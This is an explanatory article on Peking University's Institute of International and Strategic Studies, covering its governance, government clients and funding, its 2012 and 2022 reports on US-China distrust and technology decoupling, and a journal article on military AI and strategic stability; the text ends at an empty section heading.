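# Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies on AI and security

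## A university think tank that works for the Chinese government

The Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS, PKU) is a foreign-policy think tank at Peking University in Beijing. Its scholars study China's relations with the United States and other powers, edit a journal, host foreign former officials, and write reports, which outsiders never see, for Chinese ministries and Communist Party offices. Artificial intelligence is one of their subjects, mostly as part of the technology rivalry between China and the United States. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London has the same initials but is a different organisation.

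Peking University opened a Center for International and Strategic Studies in May 2007 and turned it into the present institute in October 2013. Formally, the institute is a unit of the university's School of International Studies, although it carries the name of the whole university. Seventeen of the School's research centres and institutions met in January 2022 to review their year's work and study new university rules for managing such bodies, according to the School's collected newsletters for 2022 (*2022年简讯合订本*).

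### Who runs it

Wang Jisi, one of China's senior specialists on the United States, led the centre from 2007 and then the institute until 2022. He worked as a labourer in the countryside from 1968 to 1978, then entered Peking University and took a master's degree there in 1983, according to the World Policy Conference's speaker biography, *Wang Jisi* (2024). According to the institute's annual report for 2025, he directed the Institute of American Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, from 1991 to 2005, and was dean of the School of International Studies until 2013.

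He also worked much more closely with the Party and government than professors usually do. From 2001 to 2009 he directed a strategic studies institute at the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains its senior officials, so he was already running a similar institute when he took charge of the university's new centre in 2007. From 2008 to 2016 he sat on the Foreign Ministry's Foreign Policy Advisory Committee.

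Yu Tiejun succeeded Wang in September 2022. *回顾 2022 · 展望 2023*, the institute's annual report for that year, attributes the change to an arrangement by "higher authorities" (上级) and gives no other reason. Wang was in his seventies, so the change may have been routine. He stayed on as founding president. Yu, until then a vice president, works on international security and East Asia. He holds three degrees from Peking University, studied in Tokyo, and has been a visiting scholar at Stanford, Harvard and MIT.

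The honorary president, Dai Bingguo, outranks them both. He is a former state councillor (a cabinet post senior to a minister) who used to oversee China's foreign policy. In 2021 he attended all of the institute's yearly conference and gave a keynote speech, according to IISS, PKU's *回顾 2021 · 展望 2022* (2021). The president at that time still answered to a council of 22 scholars, retired officers, businessmen and diplomats, including the serving ambassador to Britain. When Wang gave up the presidency in 2022, he became the council's chairman, and Yu wrote that December that a new council was being formed. The annual reports from 2023 on name no council members and describe the institute simply as run by its president.

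Very few people work at the institute full time. It named 11 staff in 2025, including research assistants, an accountant, an editor and a media officer, and one of the 11 left in September. Professors with jobs elsewhere do most of the thinking. The president and two of the vice presidents teach at the School. Of the ten "senior research fellows" (the Chinese title is closer to "specially invited researcher"), seven have their main posts at Peking University, two at Renmin University and one at Fudan University. Only one of the ten, Qi Haotian, lists technology among his research interests. A fellow's article or conference trip may have no connection to the institute beyond a line in a biography, so it may not reflect the institute's views on AI.

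### Clients and money

The institute says its standing clients include the Party's central foreign affairs office, the Foreign Ministry, the Party's International Department (which handles relations with foreign political parties), and two People's Liberation Army institutions, the National Defense University and the Academy of Military Science. In 2025 the Foreign Ministry named it a "key cooperative institution" for policy research from 2025 to 2027, its sixth consecutive term since 2009.

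The annual reports also list each year's projects. The table draws on IISS, PKU (2023), the institute's *Annual Report 2024* and its report for 2025. It leaves out academic grants and internal projects.

| Year | Commissions from state and Party bodies | Projects with foundation money | Staff named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | New: an unnamed ministry or commission (1), Commerce Ministry (1). Continuing: office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (1), Education Ministry (1) | China-United States Exchange Foundation (number not given); Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japan (1) | 11 |
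| 2024 | New: Foreign Ministry (2), National Security Commission (2), Commerce Ministry (1), Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress (1) | China-United States Exchange Foundation (2 new, 1 continuing) | 11, of whom 2 left |
| 2025 | New: National Security Commission (2), Foreign Ministry (1), Commerce Ministry (1), Beijing's municipal security commission (1), Chinese Academy of Social Sciences with the Party's Publicity Department (1) | Pacific International Exchange Foundation (1 new); China-United States Exchange Foundation (1 continuing) | 11, of whom 1 left |

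The National Security Commission is the Party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that coordinates security policy. For AI, the most interesting client is the cyberspace office, which is the same organisation as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator and censor. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) explains that companies must pass the office's review before they can offer generative AI products to the Chinese public. The office commissioned a study from the institute in 2021 and another in 2022, and one was still running in 2023. The institute published neither their subjects nor their findings, so there is no way to tell whether any were about AI.

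The same goes for nearly all the government work. The reports contain no sums of money, so nobody outside can say whether the state or the foundations pay for more of the institute, and for most commissions there is only a client and a number. (The institute does print the titles of its students' projects. One in 2023 dealt with social media, conversational AI and the shaping of political values.)

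There is equally little evidence that anyone acted on the advice. The institute had written 72 reports for the Education Ministry by the end of 2023, and in 2022 it recorded two "certificates of adoption", documents in which an office confirms that it has used a report. Top leaders have written comments on the fellow Zhao Minghao's policy papers several times, according to his biography in the 2023 report. Chinese policy scholars prize such comments, but a comment does not show that policy changed.

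### What makes it a Chinese university think tank

A university think tank of this kind might be defined as a research unit inside a Chinese public university whose professors advise the government on policy, largely on commission. The institute fits this definition. A ministry's own research arm does not, because no university employs its staff. An ordinary academic department does not either, because its professors may advise officials individually, but the department doesn't regularly take on policy studies.

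With "American" in place of "Chinese", this definition would also fit many policy centres at universities in the United States, some of which take government contracts too. The difference is who governs the university. Elmgren and Guest quote a 2022 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that the Party "exercises extensive control over university administration, staffing, and research priorities." Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, add that university presidents are generally Party officials. The definition should therefore include that the Party, through the university, ultimately decides who leads the unit and what it may work on. The change of president in 2022 is consistent with that, even if the "higher authorities" were only the university's own leadership.

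### How independent it can be

One reason to doubt the institute's independence is that it works for the Foreign Ministry. If it wants a seventh term as the ministry's partner, it has a reason not to tell the ministry that its policy is failing. The institute also doesn't claim to stand apart from the government. In the 2025 report, Yu writes of "engaging more proactively in aligning with and serving national strategy." In July of that year, he toured Belgium and France at the invitation of the Foreign Ministry's policy planning department and met scholars, journalists and Chinese-invested companies. His hosts could reasonably have wondered whether he was speaking as a scholar or on behalf of the government.

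In the annual report for 2022, Yu also thanks the China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong body that pays for research and visits, for years of support. He names its leader, Tung Chee-hwa, who was Hong Kong's first chief executive after 1997. Tung was at that time a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body through which the Party works with people outside its ranks. American critics see the foundation as an instrument of Party influence abroad. In 2018 the University of Texas at Austin turned down its money after Senator Ted Cruz objected.

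The institute also thanks the Tung Foundation of Hong Kong and the Pacific International Exchange Foundation, but its range of private donors is narrower than it looks. Huang Dizhong, the Pacific International Exchange Foundation's secretary-general in 2023, is also listed in the same annual report as special assistant at the China-United States Exchange Foundation, where he was vice chairman by 2025.

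Government money doesn't by itself make a think tank a mouthpiece, however. RAND, the American research organisation, also relies largely on federal contracts. A ministry can get praise from its own press office, so it goes to a professor for an assessment it doesn't already have. Because the study stays closed, the professor can be blunter than in print. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as among the main channels by which policy ideas and foreign perspectives reach the leadership, and academics would be of little use in that role if they only repeated the leadership's own views. The institute has also worked with Johns Hopkins University and Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, both of which could learn the official Chinese position without its help.

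This reply seems right about candour but weak about independence, since the Pentagon does not choose RAND's president. Outsiders also cannot check whether the closed reports are blunt. The best public test is a 2022 report on technology competition with the United States, which the institute published but evidently could not keep online for long. The institute's public work is therefore best read as informed opinion within limits that somebody else sets. Its silence on a subject is poor evidence of what its scholars think.

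### Which Chinese body does what

Foreign readers easily credit the institute with work done by its neighbours, most likely the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at nearby Tsinghua University. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads CISS, which runs the long-standing unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington. CISS is also a university think tank by the definition above, and two of the institute's senior research fellows, Zhao Minghao and Li Chen, are also affiliated with it.

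Two other think tanks in the same circles are on the government side. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies is the Shanghai city government's foreign-policy think tank. Specialists generally treat the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a much larger body in Beijing, as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Peking University's institute has ties to both. Zhai Kun, another of its fellows, ran departments at the China Institutes from 2007 to 2014, and the president of the Shanghai Institutes is a regular guest at the North Pavilion Dialogue, the Peking University institute's yearly conference.

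Peking University has a separate Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding, led by Wang Dong, who is also deputy director of the university's office for humanities and social sciences. He attends the conference too, but in 2024 Wang Jisi's institute listed him as a domestic guest rather than one of its own participants. A statement that "Peking University" has held talks or taken a position on AI may therefore refer to Wang Dong's institute, Wang Jisi's, or neither.

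None of these bodies tests AI models. Elmgren and Guest describe the main technical organisations that do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry, runs a testing platform called Fangsheng, which checks models' output for gender bias, violent content and signs such as "appeals for rights" by the AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions whose topics include help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has a platform called FlagEval, whose "safety and values" category covers assistance with cyberattacks and content "harmful to the national image." The institute, which has research assistants and an accountant, appears to lack the engineers and computing power that this work needs.

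Elmgren and Guest, who made the most systematic survey of China's AI safety institutions, do not list the institute. They looked for Chinese counterparts to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in late 2023, using English-language reporting, Chinese government documents, and Mandarin searches on Google and Sogou, a Chinese search engine. To qualify, a body needed close links to the government and a record in technical research, standards, or cooperation on AI safety.

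The institute's lack of a laboratory can't fully explain its absence from the list, because Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance was included mainly for its conferences and international dialogues. A more likely reason is that AI is not the main subject of Peking University's institute. Elmgren and Guest leave out CISS as a counterpart in its own right for that reason, which applies even more strongly here. Their survey does include Peking University as one of several institutions behind the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, but it doesn't list the institute itself.

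In February 2025 China presented its own official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at a summit in Paris. It is a network of existing organisations, most of which had already been described in IAPS's 2024 survey, according to the survey's web page, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Singer and colleagues traced how the network came about and put Tsinghua at its centre, reporting that it uses the university's telephone number and postal address. They profile four people who helped to build it: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, Fu Ying, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The first three are at Tsinghua, and none of the four is on the Peking University institute's lists of leaders and fellows.

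## Strategic distrust and technology decoupling: the reports of 2012 and 2022

### The 2012 report

In March 2012, when the institute was still a centre, the Brookings Institution published *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust*, by Wang Jisi and Kenneth Lieberthal, a Brookings China specialist who had worked on the White House's National Security Council. Lieberthal and Wang (2012) began by asking why each government seemed to be growing more suspicious of the other's long-term aims, even though the two held more than sixty regular dialogues a year, their presidents had met ten times since 2009, and each side knew the other's positions well.

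Wang wrote a chapter on how China's leaders saw the United States, Lieberthal wrote one on how America's leaders saw China, and neither edited the other's chapter. They wrote the analysis and the recommendations together. They hoped officials on each side would learn what the other side really suspected, from someone who knew the people concerned. Both chapters cover the upper ranks of government in general, not public opinion. The centre at Peking University supported the study and published the Chinese edition, which reverses the order of the authors' names (Wang and Lieberthal 2012).

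"Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust" (2012) defines strategic distrust as the belief that the other country intends to achieve its long-term goals at the expense of your own side's "core prospects and interests." "Strategic" here means long-term, not military, so two governments can quarrel over exchange rates without strategic distrust or cooperate on North Korea despite a great deal of it. A Chinese official has it if he thinks that American policies on Taiwan, the dollar and human rights are all meant to keep China weak. The paper's main concern is that this belief can be self-fulfilling, because each side prepares for the other's hostility and the preparations look hostile.

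Wang wrote that since the financial crisis of 2008, many Chinese officials had decided that China was a first-class power and that America was in decline. The American economy was eight times the size of China's in 2003 and less than three times its size by 2012. These officials expected Washington to try to stop China's rise and believed it wanted to bring down Communist Party rule. When Google complained in 2010 about official interference in its Chinese business, many in political circles suspected that the American government was behind the complaint. Many Chinese economists and opinion leaders also regarded climate change as a Western plot to hold back developing countries, although Wang thought the top leaders might know better.

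Lieberthal found less distrust in Washington. Most decision makers there still thought a constructive relationship was possible, but they didn't know what China would do with its new strength. American intelligence officers reported that Chinese officials talked in private as if every American gain were a Chinese loss. The Pentagon saw China building weapons to use against its aircraft carriers. Rare earth metals, which are needed for electronics and clean energy, were another source of distrust. China supplied over 90% of them, and when it restricted exports in 2010 and 2011, foreign companies could get enough only by moving production to China, where their technology was easier to steal.

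In the joint chapters, Lieberthal and Wang put the distrust down to three causes:

- The two countries have different political traditions, values and cultures.
- Neither understands how the other makes policy, so each sees a plan where there is none. Americans took the foreign investments of Chinese state companies for a grand strategy, when the companies were mostly chasing profits separately. Chinese officials took American charities and churches for fronts of the CIA.
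- The gap in power between them seemed to be closing.

They thought the clash of political systems was unlikely to change much, and advised the governments to work on understanding each other's politics and acting together abroad.

Most of the recommendations are for more talks, though the authors admit that they don't agree on every detail. They want the two countries' leaders and armed forces to discuss which deployments would let China defend its core interests while America keeps its promises to its allies. They also propose regular three-way dialogues, one with Japan and one with India, as well as an investment treaty and more Chinese investment in American factories and infrastructure.

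Their proposals on cyber issues were more modest, because the two governments had no shared definition of a cyber attack, didn't know each other's red lines, and found it hard to tell who was behind an attack. They suggested that officials begin by explaining how each government organised its cyber work, then develop a common vocabulary and discuss norms and acceptable practices. They did not propose a cyber treaty or a ban on any kind of attack. The study does not discuss AI.

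Its main advice on technology was that the Obama administration should finish its review of export controls before the November 2012 election. Most observers expected the review to loosen the rules. Beijing had long taken America's wide restrictions on technology exports as proof that Washington distrusted it, and Lieberthal and Wang warned that failure to finish the review in time might deepen Chinese distrust.

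### Objections to it

Yaping Wang (2012), in *Is U.S.-China Distrust Inevitable?* in *The Diplomat*, suggested that the distrust may come from fundamental disagreements over political institutions, values and geostrategic interests rather than from misunderstanding. If so, better understanding won't remove the distrust and might deepen it, for example if officials learn that the other side really does want their government to fall.

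Lieberthal and Wang had partly conceded this, since they list political values as a cause of distrust and say it is nearly impossible to change. But they treat the narrowing power gap as something the two governments can address, and that gap was not a misunderstanding either, because China's economy was catching up. Talks could change only how each side reacted to that.

Keck (2014), also writing in *The Diplomat*, went further and called mutual trust a desirable but unrealistic goal. The study's own figures support his view, since more than sixty dialogues a year had not produced trust and it is hard to see why a few more would. The study also recommended that, if the talks failed, the two leaderships should work out how to cooperate and limit conflict despite their distrust. Given what happened later, it should probably have devoted more space to that.

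American hawks drew a different lesson. The Washington Examiner's *Be Unashamedly Wary of China's Rise* stressed that even an establishment figure like Lieberthal now conceded that the Chinese saw the relationship as a zero-sum game. One side can thus treat a candid account of the other's suspicions as evidence of hostility, which is the opposite of what the authors wanted. The account is also hard to check, because the study has only eight footnotes and most of its claims about what leaders believe rest on the word of two well-connected men.

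### The 2022 report

American policy moved in the opposite direction from what Lieberthal and Wang had recommended. From 2017 the Trump administration restricted and sanctioned Chinese technology companies, and in December 2018 Canada arrested the finance chief of the telecoms company Huawei over alleged breaches of American sanctions on Iran. People began to speak of technology decoupling, the deliberate cutting of ties between the United States and China in research, supply chains and high-tech trade.

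On 30 January 2022, the institute published its own assessment, under a title that Asia Times translates as *The strategic competition between the US and China in technology areas: analysis and outlook*. Wang planned it, and five other researchers and doctoral students drafted it. The text on the institute's account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, was only about 7,600 characters long, and The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* treats it as the summary of a longer study.

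The team began with general measures of science. According to Asia Times, China had caught up with the United States in the number of scientific papers, but not in citations or originality. It applied for more patents, but they were of lower quality and companies turned fewer into products. By 2025 it would have twice as many doctoral students in science and engineering, but many would go to work in the United States.

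The researchers then compared the two countries in three fields. In information technology, decoupling had a "huge impact" on China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. American sanctions disrupted the research and daily business of Chinese companies, and students found it hard to plan their studies in the United States. In aerospace, the two countries depended on each other least. China had built a complete military and space industry of its own, somewhat behind America's, but it still bought airliners or their core parts from the West.

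The comparison in AI was more mixed. The China Project credits the United States with strength in computing power, algorithms and chips, and China with strength in data. China led in perception, which covers face recognition, speech recognition and computer vision. But the researchers thought China "lags far behind the US" in talent, because its universities had begun to train AI specialists only about three years before. Of China's top AI talent, 34% had stayed to work in China and 56% had moved to the United States. Of the Chinese who had studied AI in the United States, 88% stayed there and 10% went home.

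The team gave no source for these percentages. They look like the figures in *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020) by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, which followed researchers who had papers at one leading AI conference in 2019. If so, they describe an elite group of researchers in a single year, not Chinese AI graduates in general.

### Does China lose more?

The researchers concluded that decoupling would hurt both countries and that "it appears that it would cost China more." The case for this has four steps:

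1. Washington has largely settled on cutting China off in chipmaking and AI, and the links that survive will be in goods that are low-tech or low in value.
2. China needs American technology in these fields more than America needs China's.
3. An "alliance of tech democracies" will act together, so China can't buy elsewhere what America refuses to sell.
4. China can't quickly make its own substitutes, because so many of its best scientists work in the United States.

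The prediction about chips came true within nine months. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its policy has been less consistent since then. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again a few months later. In AI, some of the surviving links are high-tech. Chinese companies release some of their best models as open weights, which anyone, including an American competitor, can download and run.

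China still depends on foreign technology, although the dependence is less one-sided than it looked. *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, finds China well behind the West in several critical technologies and warns against thinking that it is close to self-sufficiency. But China also has growing control over key global supply chains, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *The Multiple Frontlines of the U.S.-China Technological Rivalry* (2026). In 2025 Beijing again restricted exports of rare earths, much as it had in the episode that alarmed Lieberthal's officials. The 2022 team seems to have given little weight to this leverage.

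The researchers were mostly right about the alliance. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by experts at Stanford and elsewhere, notes that China's five-year plan running to 2030 is the first since the United States and its partners introduced these measures. Still, the "alliance" is a set of national rules on particular machines and chips, which is much less than the complete isolation the researchers feared.

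The claim that China "lags far behind" in AI talent has held up worst. MacroPolo repeated its count for 2022 and found that 28% of top-tier AI researchers worked in China, up from 11% in 2019. In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind them. This also suggests that China has enough good people, because a country far behind in talent would be unlikely to come this close within five years.

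The conclusion that China loses more from decoupling may still be right. The loss is the difference between how far Chinese companies got with restricted chips and how far they would have got without restrictions, and a gap of some months shows only the first. Without restrictions, they might have drawn level, or they might have kept buying American chips and put less effort into making their own. The Policy Center for the New South still puts America ahead in advanced semiconductors, the area the controls affect, so the conclusion looks sound for chips but remains unproven for AI models.

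The other half of the conclusion, that America loses too, had little support in 2022. The researchers themselves saw "no apparent impact" on the American information technology industry. Better evidence came in 2025, when Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion after Washington blocked exports of its chip to China.

The team also forecast, more cautiously, that China could narrow the gap in more fields and become self-sufficient in some core technologies, but that it was a long way from surpassing America across the board. This forecast has held up well. The team advised China to keep academic exchanges open, continue investing in research, and improve how it trains and retains scientists.

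### The withdrawal

Asia Times reported that media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States covered the report on the Tuesday and Wednesday after its release, and that it disappeared from the institute's website on Thursday 3 February. On Friday, the opening day of the Beijing Winter Olympics, WeChat users who tried to open it saw a notice that it had been "deleted by the author", according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. The China Project reported that it was online for less than a day, which conflicts with the other two accounts.

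The institute gave no reason for deleting the article. It did not immediately reply to the *South China Morning Post*, which had asked on a public holiday. WeChat normally shows a different notice when it removes an article for breaking its rules, so someone with access to the institute's account probably deleted this one. It is not known whether anyone told that person to do so.

The rest is surmise. Some commentators told Asia Times that Beijing did not want publications saying that China would lose a technology war. The timing was awkward, because the Olympics were about to open and American officials were accusing China of breaking its promises under the 2020 trade deal. The China Project presumes that "the powers that be" found the report too negative. It suspects that the real offence was asking publicly whether China could find its own way in technology without America to follow, which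 cast doubt on the state's plans for innovation.

Decoupling was a permitted subject. Only a month earlier, as the South China Morning Post pointed out, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had listed the "targeted decoupling of supply chains" among the ten biggest global risks for China in 2022. A warning that decoupling is dangerous suits the official line that America is doing harm, but a finding that China would come off worse is much less welcome, particularly once Taiwanese newspapers are quoting it. Most likely, the foreign headlines made an ordinary academic paper embarrassing, and either the institute or somebody above it decided to end the embarrassment. The facts fit either an order from the Party's propaganda officials or a nervous decision by the institute's own staff.

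### Wang's English essay

A year later, much of the analysis was back online under Wang's own name. In *The Coming Technology Picture*, Wang (2023) compares China and the United States in the same three fields. The essay appeared on China-US Focus, a website run by the China-United States Exchange Foundation, and Wang Dong's institute at Peking University reposted it on 17 January 2023. It doesn't mention the withdrawn report, but it is most likely a reworked version of the same research, because Wang calls it a "study" and examines each field for technical strength, security, talent, standards and decoupling.

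In the essay, Wang still acknowledges that China leads in an "extremely small number of areas", follows in most, and will find it very hard to overtake America across the board. China has many chip companies, but they are weak and depend on foreign suppliers for the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Wang even criticises the government, writing that Chinese agencies coordinate so poorly that China's representatives take different positions in international discussions of AI.

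The essay rates Chinese AI more favorably than the press accounts of the 2022 report do. Wang puts both countries far ahead of the rest of the world and sees no "generational" gap in software and algorithms, because anyone can use open-source code. That judgment has held up better than the more pessimistic one about talent. His examples of Chinese strength are face recognition, speech recognition and medical imaging. He does not mention large language models, although ChatGPT had come out seven weeks before the repost.

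The percentages on AI talent and the statement that China would lose more are both missing, although Wang still writes that most of China's top AI talent stays in America after studying there. He now predicts "precision decoupling", in which Washington withholds the core technologies that China can't make itself and relaxes controls where the two countries are level or the goods are simple. China's drive for independence would then turn this into a "two-way decoupling". Wang may have changed his mind, since the American chip controls in force by January 2023 looked much like what he describes. The new wording is also safer, because nobody can turn it into a headline about China losing. If the missing statement caused the trouble in 2022, the institute's scholars could still describe China's weaknesses in detail, at least in English, so long as they did not conclude that China would lose more.

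### Seminars from 2023 to 2025

The institute went on discussing the subject, mostly in closed meetings. At the North Pavilion Salon, its seminar series for Chinese experts, three of the six sessions in 2023 dealt with technology and great-power rivalry. The Institute of International and Strategic Studies, Peking University's *年报* (2023), its annual report in Chinese, lists their topics:

- On 26 April the experts discussed American efforts to contain Chinese industry and technology. They covered semiconductors, solar panels, the security of research and talent, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do.
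- On 5 July they compared Chinese and American industrial policy and considered how China should respond to the Biden administration's.
- On 27 September they took up new technologies and global governance, and looked for lessons in the technology race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

None of the three has "export controls" in its title or list of topics, although it would be hard to discuss the containment of China's chip industry without mentioning them. The institute was also running an internal project that year on changes in economic and technological relations with the United States. One of its student projects aimed to identify chip technologies whose supply to China a foreign government could cut off, and to suggest responses.

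Zhao Minghao, a senior research fellow at the institute, approaches China-U.S. rivalry through geopolitics in the English-language essay *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens* (Zhao, 2024). The essay appeared on China-US Focus, and the institute put it on its own website in March 2024.

In 2025 experts discussed technology at the institute's seminars on Donald Trump's second term. According to IISS, PKU, the salon on 19 March covered competition in AI, the war in Ukraine and America's alliances, and the one on 13 May covered American technology policy and sanctions as part of a session on the tariff war. A third salon, on 4 July, covered strategic stability and military AI. The institute publishes the topics of these meetings but not what participants said, so there is no public record of whether its experts still think China has more to lose.

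## Military AI and strategic stability in the institute's journal and seminars

### The journal

The institute's scholars have said more in public about military AI than about who loses from decoupling, mainly because one of them, Qi Haotian, often writes about military AI. Qi is the only senior research fellow who lists technology among his interests, and he published a long English article on military AI in the institute's journal, the *China International Strategy Review*.

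China International Strategy Review began in 2008 as a yearly volume in Chinese. An English book edition started in 2012 and ran for six years, and in 2019 the institute and the academic publisher Springer Nature turned it into a journal with two issues a year. World Affairs Press publishes the Chinese edition. According to the journal's *Aims and scope*, the articles express their authors' views, not the institute's. Still, Wang Jisi has served as editor-in-chief and Yu Tiejun is executive editor, so the institute's leaders have a say in what is published.

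Clarivate added the English journal to its Emerging Sources Citation Index in November 2024, when Scopus and EBSCO, two large academic databases, already covered it (Cui, 2024, *Good News*). The journal received its first impact factor, 1.2, in June 2025, which ranked it 87th of 169 journals in international relations. The figure means that scholars cited its articles from the previous two years 1.2 times each on average.

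Unlike its London namesake, the institute does not seem to publish a separate yearly strategic assessment. The Review used to fill that role, and in the preface to the 2019 Chinese edition the institute still called it the thirteenth in a series of yearly reports. The institute's 2025 publication list includes the Review, two books and 45 short papers, but no annual survey. The nearest equivalent is a year-end meeting, which on 4 December 2025 covered relations with the United States and Japan, the war in Ukraine and the Middle East. AI was not among the listed topics.

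AI is a minor subject in the journal too. The contents lists of seven of its 15 English issues contain 96 articles and book reviews, and only two are plainly about AI. One is Qi's, and the other is Shuxian Luo's 2022 article on how the two countries' crisis-management arrangements should deal with military AI, in IISS, PKU's *CISR Vol.4, No.2*. The other eight issues may contain more. Some authors write about technology more generally. IISS, PKU's *CISR Vol.7. No.2* (2025), for example, includes an article on military technology competition by Li Chen, another institute fellow.

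### Stability and intelligentization

Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race. Between nuclear powers, it depends mostly on the ability to retaliate. If China can absorb an American attack and still fire back, neither government gains by attacking, and neither has to launch quickly for fear of losing its missiles.

Intelligentization (智能化) is the Chinese term for building AI into military forces. It follows "informatization", the military use of information technology. For example, informatization lets a radar send its picture to a distant ship, and intelligentization adds software that decides which object in the picture is a threat. China's army has officially been working on both, but in 2020 a Defence Ministry spokesman admitted that the army was still far from strong even in informatized warfare.

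Qi (2022), in *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability*, examines what happens to stability when both armed forces adopt military AI at the same time. He argues that AI can undermine stability both when it works and when it fails. The article belongs to the second issue for 2021 but was published online in January 2022.

### What Qi grants and what he disputes

Armed forces hope that AI will sort drone footage and other intelligence faster than people can, as the Pentagon's Project Maven is meant to do. They also want drones that fly beside crewed fighters and keep operating when no human can direct them. Some planners expect a complete change in warfare, with battles too fast and complicated for people to follow. Qi reduces these hopes to better "situational awareness", the ability to perceive one's surroundings, understand them and predict how they will change.

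He took the hopes for military AI seriously. The Pentagon's unclassified AI budget rose from $600 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021. He thought China was behind in algorithms and high-end chips but had fewer obstacles to collecting data. He also accepted that AI could make China and the United States safer, because better war games might show leaders where a reckless move would lead.

He disputes the myth that AI can provide complete situational awareness. He argues that machines are better than people at perceiving the current state of a battlefield but worse at understanding where it is heading. He says AI has no common sense, only "statistical inputs and probabilistic outputs", and tends to treat all opponents as if they reason in the same way.

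Part of Qi's argument has aged badly. He wrote that the current family of algorithms might be running out of potential, but ChatGPT came out ten months after his article. He also treated all existing AI as narrow, meaning built for one task, whereas general-purpose models now reason and write software across many fields. His point about data has held up better. China and the United States have not fought each other since the Korean War, so there are few examples from which a machine could learn what a modern war between them looks like.

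### The risks

Qi derives six risks from AI's strengths, the most theoretical of which comes from game theory. Two enemies who expect to keep dealing with each other may find restraint worthwhile, because by attacking today they would lose the later benefits of restraint. Qi gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the logic. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 points a round to each side, while a surprise attack earns 5 points once and makes every later round worth only 1. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, restraint is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total and attack is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half, and weapons accurate enough to end the contest at once lower *p*.

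The next two risks are nuclear. AI could help a stronger power find and track a weaker one's missiles and submarines, and the weaker power may panic even if its rival only seems able to do this. AI could also let conventional weapons destroy nuclear ones in their silos. A government that saw conventional missiles coming towards its silos might fire its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

The others are about how people fight and decide:

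- In cyber operations, defensive measures can look like preparations for an attack, and each side may feel that it must use its capabilities quickly or lose them.
- Faster decisions leave less time for diplomacy. Even where a person makes the final choice, the machine determines what that person sees.
- A system that cares only about efficiency might recommend killing civilians. Qi recalls cases in which shepherds spotted special forces, including Americans in Afghanistan, and the missions failed.

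AI's weaknesses create further risks. A system trained on limited data may fail when an enemy does something new, and it may not distinguish a bluff from a real assault. Opponents can also fool it, and Qi worries that a third party could do so to set China and the United States against each other. Its reasoning is opaque, so commanders may not know when to distrust it. It also learns from past operations but cannot distinguish which of their lessons are morally acceptable.

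Qi focuses much more on American threats to China's deterrent than on Chinese threats to America's. This is partly fair, since America has a much larger nuclear arsenal. But he also attributes the political "AI-mania" to the United States in particular, although he cites several Chinese military writers who sound just as enthusiastic.

### An encounter at sea

Qi mentions that an autonomous system might manoeuvre too close to another country's warship. He doesn't develop the example, but it shows how the risks he describes combine.

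Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate are following each other in the South China Sea. The destroyer has an AI system that identifies nearby objects and recommends a response within 20 seconds. The frigate's captain needs five minutes to consult headquarters. A Chinese drone loses its radio link and drifts towards the destroyer. The American system learned from exercises in which drones on that course were attacking, so it reports an attack. The American captain is formally in control, but he has 20 seconds and a screen that shows a threat, so he shoots the drone down. The Chinese captain, who knows only that the Americans have opened fire, has to decide whether to wait for headquarters.

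AI has made this worse because it acts too fast for anyone to call the frigate and is too limited to recognise a fault. The effects would also last beyond that day, because the Chinese navy might respond by letting its captains fire without asking or by buying a similar system.

The example doesn't prove that slower, human decisions are safer. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, although the ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing. A better system might have correctly identified the drifting drone and given the captain time to check. Safety therefore depends largely on whether navies use the time AI saves to check targets or to fire sooner.

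### What he proposes

Qi thinks the usual remedy, a "human in the loop" who must approve each action, solves only part of the problem, because that person may be relying on false or biased information. He wants the two governments to agree on definitions, discuss how existing law limits military AI, and talk regularly about fail-safe mechanisms and AI-driven cyberattacks.

He then lists steps that he admits are "currently low in feasibility". The countries could exchange their military AI doctrines, keep AI weapons out of sensitive areas, and limit the use of AI in nuclear command. They could also agree not to attack each other's nuclear command systems and not to use autonomous weapons against missile submarines and other strategic forces. These measures would do the most to reduce the nuclear risks, so his more realistic proposals don't address his gravest worries very well.

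Qi adds that the "ultimate way" to make such systems safe is to have them learn and understand human values, but he doesn't explain how. This proposal is also hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, since a machine without common sense is unlikely to understand values.

### Four kinds of relationship

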